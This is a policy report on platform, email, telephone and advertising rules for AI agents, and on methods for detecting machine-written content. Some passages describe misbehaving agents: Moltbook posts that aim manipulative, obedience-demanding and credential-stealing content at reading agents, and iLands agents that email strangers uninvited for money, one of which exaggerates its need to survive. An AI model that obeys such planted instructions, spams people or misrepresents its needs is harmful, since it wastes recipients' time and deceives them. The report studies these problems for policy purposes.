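In September Reddit stopped recommending posts and comments from accounts that had not verified or registered when asked, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*. Reddit also began telling readers when it had removed a post because the account was automated and had broken its spam rules. Losing recommendations is milder than a ban and a proportionate response to mere suspicion, since the account stays open and its holder can fix the problem. But someone who refuses the check to protect their privacy loses reach without having broken any other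 rule.

Reddit is also closing its public API. It stopped taking new requests for access on 31 October 2026 and plans to end the remaining access in March 2027. Bots must move to Reddit's Developer Platform, a change Reddit says will reduce scraping and automated abuse. The Next Web (2026) reported a $1 million programme to help developers move. Some communities rely on bots whose developers disappeared long ago, and Reddit has asked moderators to report these cases.

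Requiring an official interface gives Reddit much better control over bots. It also lets Reddit decide which outside tools can keep operating, including tools that compete with its own. An operator with this requirement should publish its prices and its reasons for refusing access, so that developers can tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

### Federated servers

No company can set the rules for all of Mastodon. Administrators can admit AI agents to their own servers or cut off other servers that admit them. They can also take the milder step of limiting another server, which hides its posts from people who don't already follow their authors. Account holders can mark their own accounts as automated.

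If one Mastodon server hosts 2,000 agents and 30 people, an administrator elsewhere can block all the agents at once by blocking that server. This saves a volunteer the work of examining each account, but it also cuts the 30 people off from their friends on the administrator's server. X's threat to suspend associated accounts has the same flaw, though on Mastodon the 30 people can at least move to another server.

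A block protects only the server that adopts it. If 1,000 administrators want to keep the agents out, each has to block them or subscribe to a shared list, and the agents' owner can start again under a new domain name. But one administrator's mistake does less damage than a mistake by X. An account holder who has lost access to one server can still reach readers on the others, and people who enjoy talking to agents can join a server that allows agents.

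### Moltbook, a site for agents

Unlike the other designs, a separate venue lets agents post as much as they like without taking attention from human writers. Moltbook tried this on a large scale. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, according to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). Some appeared to found a religion and others declared humanity obsolete, which brought the site worldwide publicity.

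Moltbook's main difficulty was keeping people out. The security company Wiz found that the site had left its database unsecured and that its claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent. Moltbook later added a test meant to admit only agents, but a person can solve it by hand or with a language model.

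*When Agents Talk*, by the research company 10a Labs (2026), studied what the agents were reading. The company collected 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over 17 days, and a language model classed 18.28% of the posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

| Class | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, such as flattery, fear appeals or demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
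| Toxic, such as insults or harassment | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Malicious, such as scams or attempts to steal passwords | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but not sorted further | 513 | 0.22% |

Experts who checked about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often about the manipulative class, which 10a Labs says may be too broad. A classifier can easily mislabel agents' discussions about whether to obey humans as manipulative. The toxic and malicious classes together make up about 5% of posts, a safer figure to quote than 18%. The malicious class is the most reliable because a security expert reviewed the posts in it. One of those posts offered agents free use of an AI model through a server that could have recorded everything they sent.

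The share of posts that are harmful can also differ from the share of agents that post them. Two spam campaigns, apparently run by one person, produced 7,179 posts on 31 January, including 4,999 in a single minute. If the model classed all of them as harmful, that person accounted for about 17% of the harmful posts in the study. 10a Labs can show what an agent was likely to come across on Moltbook, but it did not measure how many agents obeyed the malicious instructions, or whether an agent or a person wrote them.

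Li, at Tsinghua University, tried to answer the question of authorship from the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent usually wakes at fixed intervals of four hours or more, checks the site and decides whether to post. A person can tell it to post at any moment, which disturbs the rhythm. Li measured the disturbance with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

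If the gaps between an agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average is 4 hours and the coefficient of variation is about 0.18. If the gaps are half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the coefficient is about 1.44. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% were below 0.5, 36.8% were above 1 and 36.7% were in between.

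Li found some support for this reading elsewhere in the data. Among the agents with the most irregular timing, 28.5% belonged to owners whose Twitter accounts had no followers, compared with 18.3% among those with the most regular timing. A 44-hour shutdown provided another test because every agent needed new login credentials afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that people who were actively directing their agents noticed and reconnected them first.

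The shutdown is good evidence only if the calculation leaves out the gap it caused. An agent with ten gaps of exactly 4 hours and one gap of 44 hours would score about 1.5, and so would look human-prompted even though nobody had prompted it.

Regular timing can make an account look more autonomous than it is. It shows that a schedule triggered the posts, but the owner may have dictated every word in advance. Li's claim that people overwhelmingly drove Moltbook's viral stories goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Three of the six stories began with accounts that posted irregularly, one with an account of mixed timing, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. Still, none began with a clearly autonomous agent, which is a good reason to distrust screenshots that seem to show AI agents plotting against humanity.

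An operator could use the timing of posts to choose which accounts to examine, but should not suspend anyone on that basis alone. Judged by timing, a parish council that schedules its notices for nine every morning would look more automated than most of the agents on Moltbook did.

### Who answers for an agent

When an agent misbehaves, an operator could hold three parties responsible. The account holder decided to run it and usually wrote its instructions. The host runs the agent software, often as a paid service. The developer trained the underlying model.

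X makes account holders "ultimately responsible" for what their accounts and any connected apps do. A company that automates other people's accounts must explain what its software will do, get each user's express consent and stop as soon as the user asks.

The account holder is usually the right one to hold responsible for an AI agent's posts. On Moltbook, people write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, so they can change its behaviour or switch it off. But an agent can also take instructions from strangers. If it reads a malicious post and starts advertising a cryptocurrency, the account holder did not choose that message. The account holder should have to stop the agent and remove the advertisements, but the platform's operator has less reason to ban them than if they had ordered the advertisements.

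The host matters more when one fault affects many accounts. If a faulty update made 10,000 customers' agents answer every message twice, suspending all those customers would punish people who did nothing wrong. The platform could instead stop the duplicate replies in minutes by blocking the host's access until it fixed the fault. Platforms can't do this with OpenClaw, because people run it on their own computers and there is no host company to block.

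The developer is the least directly involved in posting but may be able to detect coordination that the platform cannot. If one customer asks a model to write complaints in the voices of 400 different tenants, the developer could notice the pattern, while the platform would see 400 seemingly unconnected accounts.

Developers' usage policies already forbid much of this. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited spam, impersonation, political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content in September 2025, but still prohibited political uses that deceive people or target voters. Under OpenAI's wording, the tenants' agent might break the rules just by arguing for rent control, even though X would let it post those arguments and no law forbids them.

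An operator can reasonably expect a developer to enforce its own policies and act on reports of abuse. Holding the developer responsible for every post would be a mistake, because the developer would then have to monitor the private requests of millions of customers who never post anything.

### Admitting agents without a flood

Some people need assistive software to use a platform at all. In 2023, third-party Reddit apps offered accessibility features that Reddit's official app lacked (Fortune, 2023). When Reddit began charging for its API that year, it said that some noncommercial accessibility apps would keep free access, as would moderators' tools and bots (Fortune, 2023). An AI agent could go further by reading a long thread to a blind user, summarising the replies and posting her answer. She would still be the one taking part in the discussion, but a strict ban on automation would treat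 her as a spammer.

Some accounts are useful because a program runs them. An automated account can post an earthquake warning at any hour without waiting for a person to type it. In its guidance, X approves of earthquake alerts, live match scores and separate weather accounts for New York and Los Angeles.

Another argument for admitting agents is that banning every AI-run account encourages developers to hide theirs. A developer who declares an account will lose it, while one who hides it may keep it for months. Reddit's rule gives developers a reason to register, because suspected bots that don't register stop appearing in recommendations. X's rule gives developers of AI reply bots less reason to be honest, because they must wait for written approval while dishonest competitors start posting at once. X could reduce this disadvantage by promising an answer within a fixed time.

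Disclosure does not limit how much anyone can post. Every account on Moltbook was supposed to belong to an AI agent, so readers needed no label, but someone still posted 4,999 times in a minute.

A cap on each account's posts fails if one person can open many accounts. Moltbook averages 88 agents per person, so a cap of ten posts a day per agent would still allow the average person 880. The platform operator would need to cap each account holder's total, which requires knowing which accounts belong to the same holder. X's requirement that each bot link to a human-managed account helps with declared bots. For undeclared bots, the operator would need some form of proof of personhood.

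Requiring a human tap limits volume in another way. The scheduling service Postpone lost its access to Reddit's API in November 2025, so its users now get a notification when a post is due and must publish it themselves. This takes about 20 seconds, hardly a burden for someone who posts once a day. A spammer with 5,000 posts would need almost 28 hours:

5,000 posts × 20 seconds = 100,000 seconds

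The delay works even if AI wrote every word, so Reddit doesn't have to detect AI-written text. But a well-funded campaign can pay people to tap. The requirement is also hardest on people who find tapping difficult, so it needs an exception for assistive software.

Some limits apply to people and programs alike. In October 2026 Reddit began testing a 12-hour pause for anyone who posts nearly the same thing in too many communities. An agent can easily evade it by rewording each post. X's requirement that people invite automated replies is harder to evade this way, because it depends on what the recipient did. Under that rule the tenants' agent could answer a thousand residents who wrote to it about their leases, but it could not reply uninvited to a stranger who had complained about the rent.

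## Rules for private messages, email, calls and advertising

If a social network stops the tenants' agent from replying to a stranger who complained about her rent, the agent can look up her email address and email her instead. The email arrives whether or not she wants it, and, as with the agent's message to Rosa, nobody else can see it and correct it. It also takes time to deal with. If each recipient spends ten seconds recognising and deleting an unwanted email, a million of them take up nearly 2,800 hours, while an agent can write and send them very cheaply.

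Lawmakers have long restricted messages sent directly to individuals more than public posts, and American free speech law gives them latitude to do so. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders make a company take them off its mailing list. The law concerned sexually provocative advertisements, but the householder alone decided what counted. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on someone who doesn't want them.

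### The iLands emails

iLands is a US platform where people create AI agents with names, personalities and memories. It opened to the public on 27 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). Its agents spend tokens whenever they think or act, and they can earn more by selling services. Few people on the platform were buying, so by early September many agents were emailing strangers.

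In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the writer Ernie Smith describes receiving more than a dozen of these emails in three days. An agent called Leo Ashford told him that his website's error page repeated a myth, then offered to do his research. The agents usually asked for around $25 to do the kind of work that Smith, a freelancer, does for a living. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other offers, including a $20 fact check and descriptions of footage from surveillance cameras exposed on the internet.

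The agents also contacted academics. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money. An agent asked Adrian Barnett, a statistician in Australia, for data on possibly fraudulent research papers. He refused because the data were sensitive and he didn't know where they would end up.

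Some agents may also have tried to open accounts. A Mastodon moderator who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026) linked iLands to a wave of sign-up spam on other servers. The moderator's own server avoided the spam, which the moderator attributed to requiring newcomers to ask before joining.

Nobody outside the company knows how many emails the agents sent. The published counts come from people who received enough to complain, and the counts vary. The figure for Sebo, for example, is 40 in one account and more than 50 in the journal *Nature*, according to Mint.

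The founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. Koebler confirmed that iLands had added a link to unsubscribe from one email or from all iLands emails. Tang said the company was also considering rate limits and ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

Even if nobody ordered the emails, iLands could have foreseen that some agents would beg, because it had given them access to email and built a system in which they stop running unless someone pays for their tokens. The agents depended on strangers less than their emails implied. Their owners still bought about 80% of their tokens, according to Inc. Russia's summary of *Nature*'s report.

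### Whether disclosure is enough

Most of these agents said they were AI, often in the subject line. This let recipients filter the emails, and it let some judge an offer on its merits. The founder of the software company DB Pro gave an iLands agent some credit for researching his product before it wrote.

Recipients still had to spend time dealing with the emails when the sender disclosed that it was an AI, and not everyone noticed the disclosure. An agent called Valdris identified itself as AI when it asked the games site Rascal to announce a Dungeons & Dragons adventure it had written. Codega (2026) reports in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* that a member of staff replied without realising that Valdris was a program.

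An agent can also be honest about being AI and misleading about everything else. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child of about 12. Yun wrote that looking for work was "a survival mechanic for me". But in a post reproduced by Smith (2026), Tang explained that an agent with no tokens enters a "recoverable state". Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in it. Tang also put the average agent's spending at 230 tokens a day and the price of 1,000 tokens at about $1, so the $20 Yun wanted would have run an average agent for almost three months:

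$20 ÷ $0.23 a day ≈ 87 days

Mail filters that delete every message labelled as AI-generated would encourage people to hide their use of AI, as bans on AI-run accounts do. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email, apparently from an AI agent, that makes this argument. The sender complained that websites block declared and undeclared bots alike. Nobody has verified who wrote the email, but the argument doesn't depend on the author.

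The recipients also hadn't consented to the emails. An iLands agent made this point in a blog post, favour_ilands (2026), *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*. It said that the other agents had emailed strangers who never asked, while it wrote "where people came looking". The post ended by inviting commissions, but readers could ignore the invitation without clearing anything from their inboxes.

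People can object to an uninvited email even when it contains no request. In December 2025 an agent from AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage, emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his contributions to computing. Willison recounts that Pike was furious, though the email was openly AI-generated. Bonar, in *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, argues that automating a message doesn't remove the need for consent.

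### Email

Under the US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a company may email advertisements to strangers without their consent if it identifies itself accurately, gives a postal address and lets them opt out. Smith accused iLands of ignoring the Act, and an email selling research without a way to unsubscribe appears to break it. But the Act mainly covers commercial email, so it might not apply to an agent that only asks Sebo a question about consciousness. EU law is stricter and generally requires consent before a company sends marketing emails to individuals, with an exception for existing customers.

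Opting out works badly when there are many senders. Mint reports that iLands displayed a count of more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September. An opt-out link that stopped only one of them would have been nearly useless. Even if one link stopped them all, the recipient would have to opt out again for every similar company. Requiring consent solves this, but it blocks a first message that the recipient might have welcomed, such as a tip to a journalist.

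A reasonable compromise would allow each company's agents one uninvited email per recipient, and treat silence as a refusal. The limit has to apply to the company as a whole, because a per-agent limit would let a company with 40 agents send the same person 40 emails.

Recipients can also post a notice. Valdris did not email another games site, EN World, after reading that the site did not accept AI-generated work. Yun said it had skipped a publication for the same reason. A notice is free to post, but it only stops agents that look for and obey it.

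Mail providers enforce stricter rules than those in American law. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate their email, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing, and keep reported spam below 0.3%. Senders authenticate email with three standards. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC checks whether the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the sender address the reader sees, and tells the receiving server what to do if it doesn't.

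Authentication shows which domain sent a message, but not whether a person wrote it or whether it is true, so an AI agent's email can easily pass. Authentication does let mail providers trace complaints to the domain's owner. The emails Smith received all came from iLands' own domain, so a provider could hold the company responsible for all its agents' emails. If 10,000 of those emails reached Gmail inboxes in a day, 30 spam reports would be enough to reach Google's 0.3% limit.

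These rules are much less effective against people who use AI to send mail from their own accounts. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a rise in pitches that seem to come from someone telling a model to find 500 people, write each a customised email and send it. Five hundred messages are far below Google's threshold for bulk senders, and filters have more trouble grouping them because no two are identical.

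### Calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, responded on 8 February with a ruling on AI-generated voices.

In the ruling, the FCC declared that AI-generated voices are artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". A campaign therefore needs a person's consent before an AI voice calls their mobile phone, except in an emergency. The rules for landlines are looser and allow a few non-commercial calls a month without consent. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law, so 10,000 illegal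 calls could cost $5 million or more.

Under this rule, a call with an AI voice requires consent even if the voice identifies itself as a machine and states only facts. The law thus treats the call itself as the intrusion, which suits phone calls because recipients must stop what they are doing to find out who is calling.

The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for using an AI voice. A telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million for failing to verify them properly. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025. Rules on caller identity, which long predate voice cloning, proved at least as useful to the FCC as its new ruling.

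In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers also be required to disclose their use of AI, both when they ask for consent and at the start of each call. It proposed an exemption for people with disabilities who use an artificial voice to speak on the phone. Without the exemption, someone who has lost their voice and types what they want to say could need consent before making an ordinary call, for example to a plumber.

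The Supreme Court has since held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of this law. A judge could therefore decide that an AI voice is not "artificial", though the ordinary meaning of the word makes that unlikely.

The gap is larger for text messages. The rule on artificial voices doesn't cover writing, and in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited the law's separate rule on automatic diallers to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that needs consent before its AI agent phones 5,000 voters may not need it for the agent to text them from a list and argue with everyone who replies.

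### Advertising

Advertising companies know more about their senders than mail providers do, because advertisers have to pay. Google began requiring election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic images, video and audio in November 2023. Meta followed in January 2024 with a similar rule that also covers advertisements on social issues. Advertisers declare the material when they submit an advertisement, and Meta can reject advertisements without the declaration and penalise repeat offenders. Both companies exempt minor edits such as cropping. Neither requires disclosure of text written by AI, so the tenants' group could have a model write its whole argument and would only have to declare a fake photograph.

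In the EU, Google and Meta have stopped selling political advertising altogether. They did so because of a regulation that took full effect in October 2025, not because of AI. The regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and the amount paid, and it restricts the use of personal data to target them. Both companies complained that it was unworkable or legally uncertain, partly because it defines political advertising so broadly.

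Their withdrawal restricts advertisements made by people as well as those made by AI. A tenants' association in Lisbon can no longer pay Facebook to show residents its case for rent control, while a party with half a million followers can still post to them for free. A demanding disclosure law can thus cause a platform operator to close a channel rather than comply.

Disclosure rules do little against fraud, since criminals won't label their own fakes. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta did not do enough about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including AI-generated impersonations of public figures. It found millions of deceptive advertisements, according to Business Standard's *Meta faces EU warning over scam ads on Facebook, Instagram*. Meta rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million advertisements in a year, which shows effort but doesn't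 measure how many scams people still saw.

The Commission wants Meta to identify who is behind its advertisements, for instance by verifying advertisers. The Romanian report *Comisia Europeană acuză Meta de încălcarea regulamentului serviciilor digitale* adds that scammers often used automation to publish large numbers of advertisements from fake accounts. Verification would make fake accounts harder to create, whether or not their advertisements used AI.

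### WhatsApp's exclusion of chatbots

WhatsApp encrypts private messages, so it cannot check whether AI wrote them, but it can limit how they spread. In 2020, it stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if the message had already been forwarded many times. WhatsApp said this cut the number of such forwards by 70%. It can also decide which companies may connect software to its business service.

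In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer questions about deliveries, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp. Meta's own assistant remained available. Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system meant for businesses and their customers.

Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the exclusion in December 2025, while the European Commission opened its own investigation. Meta then offered rivals access for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms within five days (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and Meta said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).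 The order is an interim measure to prevent lasting harm to competition, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

Meta objected that the order gives "some of the largest companies in the world" free use of a product that European businesses pay for. The free use covers service messages (replies to people who wrote first), which other businesses also send free. But a chatbot may send far more of them than a shop does, so Meta has a reasonable case for charging something.

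### Safety or exclusion

A platform operator that sells its own AI can benefit from a rule that keeps out other companies' AI, even if it adopted the rule for good reasons. Its stated purpose therefore proves little. Four kinds of evidence help to separate protection from exclusion:

| Evidence | Suggests protection | Suggests exclusion | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The operator's own AI meets the same standard | Only rivals have to leave | Meta AI stayed |
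| What triggers the rule | Measured harm, such as spam reports or excess traffic | The type of company, whatever its conduct | The rule named general-purpose chatbots |
| Milder measures | The operator tried them and they failed | It started with a ban | The ban came before the fee |
| Price of access | Close to the cost of carrying the messages | Too high for rivals to stay | The EU's competition chief called it "not economically sustainable", without giving figures |

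On this evidence, the ban seems more likely to have served to exclude chatbots than to protect users. People had chosen to write to these chatbots, so the ban did not protect anyone from uninvited messages. If traffic was the problem, Meta could have capped it. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission's full decision rejected Meta's claim that technical pressures justified the exclusion, as well as the claim that the fee had restored meaningful access.

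None of these signs is conclusive. Meta can plan capacity for its own assistant more easily than for a rival's, and a company under real strain may start with a ban because it is quick. Traffic records from before October 2025 would be better evidence because they would show how much of the load came from chatbots and whether messages were arriving late. If rival chatbots return in large numbers under the Commission's order and WhatsApp still delivers messages on time, Meta will have trouble arguing that it needed to remove them.

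Google could face the same suspicion over email, because it runs Gmail and sells AI that writes emails. If it blocked all mail from other companies' agents, those companies could fairly ask whether it was protecting its users or its own product. A published limit on spam reports is much easier to defend, provided Google applies it to its own agents too. With a published limit, iLands would also know that it had to keep its spam reports under 0.3%.

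## Detecting machine content and proving that a human is present

Many of the rules described so far work only if someone can tell machines from people. Medium has to recognise an article as AI-generated before it can exclude it from recommendations, and Reddit needs a reason to suspect an account before it asks for proof that a person runs it. An operator can examine the text, look for marks or records that came with the file, watch how the account behaves, or ask the account holder to prove that they are human. No single method is enough, because people post machine-written text and programs post human-written text.

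### Text classifiers

A text classifier estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote something. Developers train most classifiers on human texts and machine-written counterparts, which differ in vocabulary and phrasing. Other classifiers use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Both kinds produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a text is labeled as AI. A lower threshold catches more machine text but raises the false positive rate, the share of human posts or accounts that the classifier wrongly flags.

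A classifier that detects AI text can stop working when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT existed and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. They trained their own detectors and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained and tested on the same model version caught nearly all the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions, which is all an operator has on the day of a release, still caught more than 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions tested this way, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta.

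These failures came with the two model versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors, rather than building up gradually as the detectors aged. An operator could therefore get an early warning by collecting some text from each new model and comparing its vocabulary with that of older ones. Retraining on newer models can also cause detectors to miss text from older ones. Detectors trained only on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4.

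An operator might try to solve this by running every detector at once. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 and counted an abstract as machine-written if any one flagged it. This caught at least 98% of the rewrites by every version, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts because the detectors made different mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

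The commercial detector Pangram is much better at avoiding false accusations than at catching machine-written text. In the same study, it wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, while the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version tested, so the current miss rates may be different.

Posts are harder to classify than abstracts because they are shorter. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tested classifiers on messages from Reddit and Telegram and found that accuracy rose with length. Commercial detectors also give conflicting results on long texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two detectors on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had classified as AI-generated, and found that GPTZero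 gave a different result on 118. In 108 of those cases, Pangram classified the article as AI-generated and GPTZero classified it as human-written.

### Errors against non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unfairness dates from 2023, when researchers found that seven popular detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as machine-written. They were almost perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which recounts the experiment, suggests that the detectors penalised writing with a limited range of expression. When the researchers used ChatGPT to make the word choices sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays.

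Several groups have since measured false positives on texts that people almost certainly wrote themselves, because the texts predate ChatGPT. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used applications to an American master's programme. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used published abstracts. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native writers. An editing company that employs one of these three researchers supplied the manuscripts.

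| Detector | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | PNAS abstracts, 2009–2018 | 0.02% | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| Pangram | Applicants, several essays each | 0.3% of applicants | Isley and colleagues |
| GPTZero | The same applicants | 0.8% of applicants | Isley and colleagues |
| Pangram and GPTZero | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
| Binoculars | Non-native manuscripts, 2018–2022 | 0.0% | Park and colleagues |
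| Fast-DetectGPT | The same manuscripts | 25.2% | Park and colleagues |
| Log-rank | The same manuscripts | 100% | Park and colleagues |

The 2023 result no longer seems to hold for the two leading commercial detectors, at least on full-length essays. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken English tests, more often than others. But the error rates were so low that they could have missed a small difference between groups. They also counted an essay as flagged only if GPTZero labelled it AI-written with high confidence. When they included "mixed" and less confident labels, the error rate per essay rose about tenfold.

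Free detectors, which a volunteer moderator is more likely to use, wrongly flagged many manuscripts. Log-rank flagged all of them, so it was useless rather than biased. Park and colleagues had no native authors to compare, but they did have each manuscript before and after a native speaker edited it. If non-native English alone caused the false positives, editing should have reduced them. Editing cut MAGE's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%.

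The direction of any bias also depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the pattern in English. A detector that treats predictable text as machine-written might therefore favour non-native writers of Czech.

Other groups have been studied less. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to identify GPT-2 text. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. The gap remained when they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words. But they could not confirm which posters were autistic, and current detectors may make different mistakes.

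Non-native writers now face a different problem, which better accuracy will not solve. When Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. A model really had rewritten the wording, so these flags are arguably correct. But the ideas were still the authors' own, and the score cannot separate a scientist who has her English polished from someone who asks a model for the whole text. LinkedIn's rule, which allows AI help with writing and penalises overuse, depends on exactly that distinction. (Software that disguises machine text defeated both detectors almost completely, so honest users may run the greater risk.)

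Human reviewers are a weak safeguard against these errors. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each. The officers would have rated an essay that GPTZero had classed as AI-written as more likely to be AI than a human essay about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The way an operator prepares text can change a detector's result. When Isley and colleagues removed page headers, essay questions and leftover formatting, the label changed for 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. A platform could make the same kind of mistake if it feeds quoted posts or standard headings into its classifier.

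### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that the developer builds into a model's output. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two before each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

Suppose a post has 200 words and half the vocabulary is favoured each time. A person who doesn't know the key would use about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A post with 140 is far outside that range:

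(140 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7 standard deviations

Fewer than one human post in ten million would score this high by chance. Unlike a classifier's error rate, this figure comes from the design of the key and doesn't depend on how well the writer knows English. But a 20-word post with the same proportion of favoured words, 14 out of 20, provides very little evidence, because about 6% of human posts of that length would score as high.

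A watermark detector finds only watermarks that a developer has added, and a platform needs the key or access to a checking service to use it. Someone who runs a freely available model at home may produce text with no watermark. Heavy editing and translation weaken a text watermark, and a list of dates is hard to watermark because its wording can vary so little. Images have more room for a watermark because a generator can alter many pixels too slightly for anyone to see, though cropping and compression may still damage it.

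A missing watermark therefore doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the text. A clear one is good evidence that a particular company's model produced the words, but it is not evidence of deception. Chambers and Kelley report that OpenAI was reluctant to release a text watermark because it might stigmatise people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native speakers. The concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company whose customers may not want others to detect their use of its product.

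### Provenance data

The main standard for provenance data is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Users see its records as Content Credentials. A camera or image generator that supports the standard records how it made the picture, calculates a digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs both with a cryptographic key. Editing software can add its own signed entry. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches, and verification software reports the mismatch.

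If the tenants' picture of a collapsed staircase came from a generator that signs its output, the network could label it without asking anyone or guessing from the pixels. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the picture is truthful, because a camera that signs its photographs will also sign one of a staged scene.

Records of a file's history also get lost. A screenshot is a new file without the original's records, and many services strip metadata from uploads. California's coming ban on knowingly removing such records will not restore those already lost. Platforms also have to read the records and act on them, and the audits listed in Indicator's *AI labels* found that platforms often fail to do so.

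Most genuine photographs still have no signed record, so an operator that treats unsigned pictures as suspect would mainly penalise people with old cameras. This policy could also endanger people who have good reasons to remove a record. For example, a tenant who photographs mould in her flat may not want her landlord to learn when she took the picture or which phone she used.

### Behavioural signals

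Operators can look at how an account behaves instead of what it posts. They can measure the gaps between posts, check whether the device reports the details an ordinary phone would, and see whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre. They can also look for links between accounts, such as 400 supposed tenants all registered from one address. These signals work in any language and on posts as short as three words.

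Network and behavioural signals can show that software probably operates an account, or that one person operates many, but they provide little evidence of who wrote the text. People also share networks and habits. Students in one hall of residence may all appear under a single internet address. Someone who uses a virtual private network to hide from an abusive ex-partner shares an address with strangers, some of whom may be spammers. The signals can also miss an agent that works through its owner's browser, as OpenClaw agents can.

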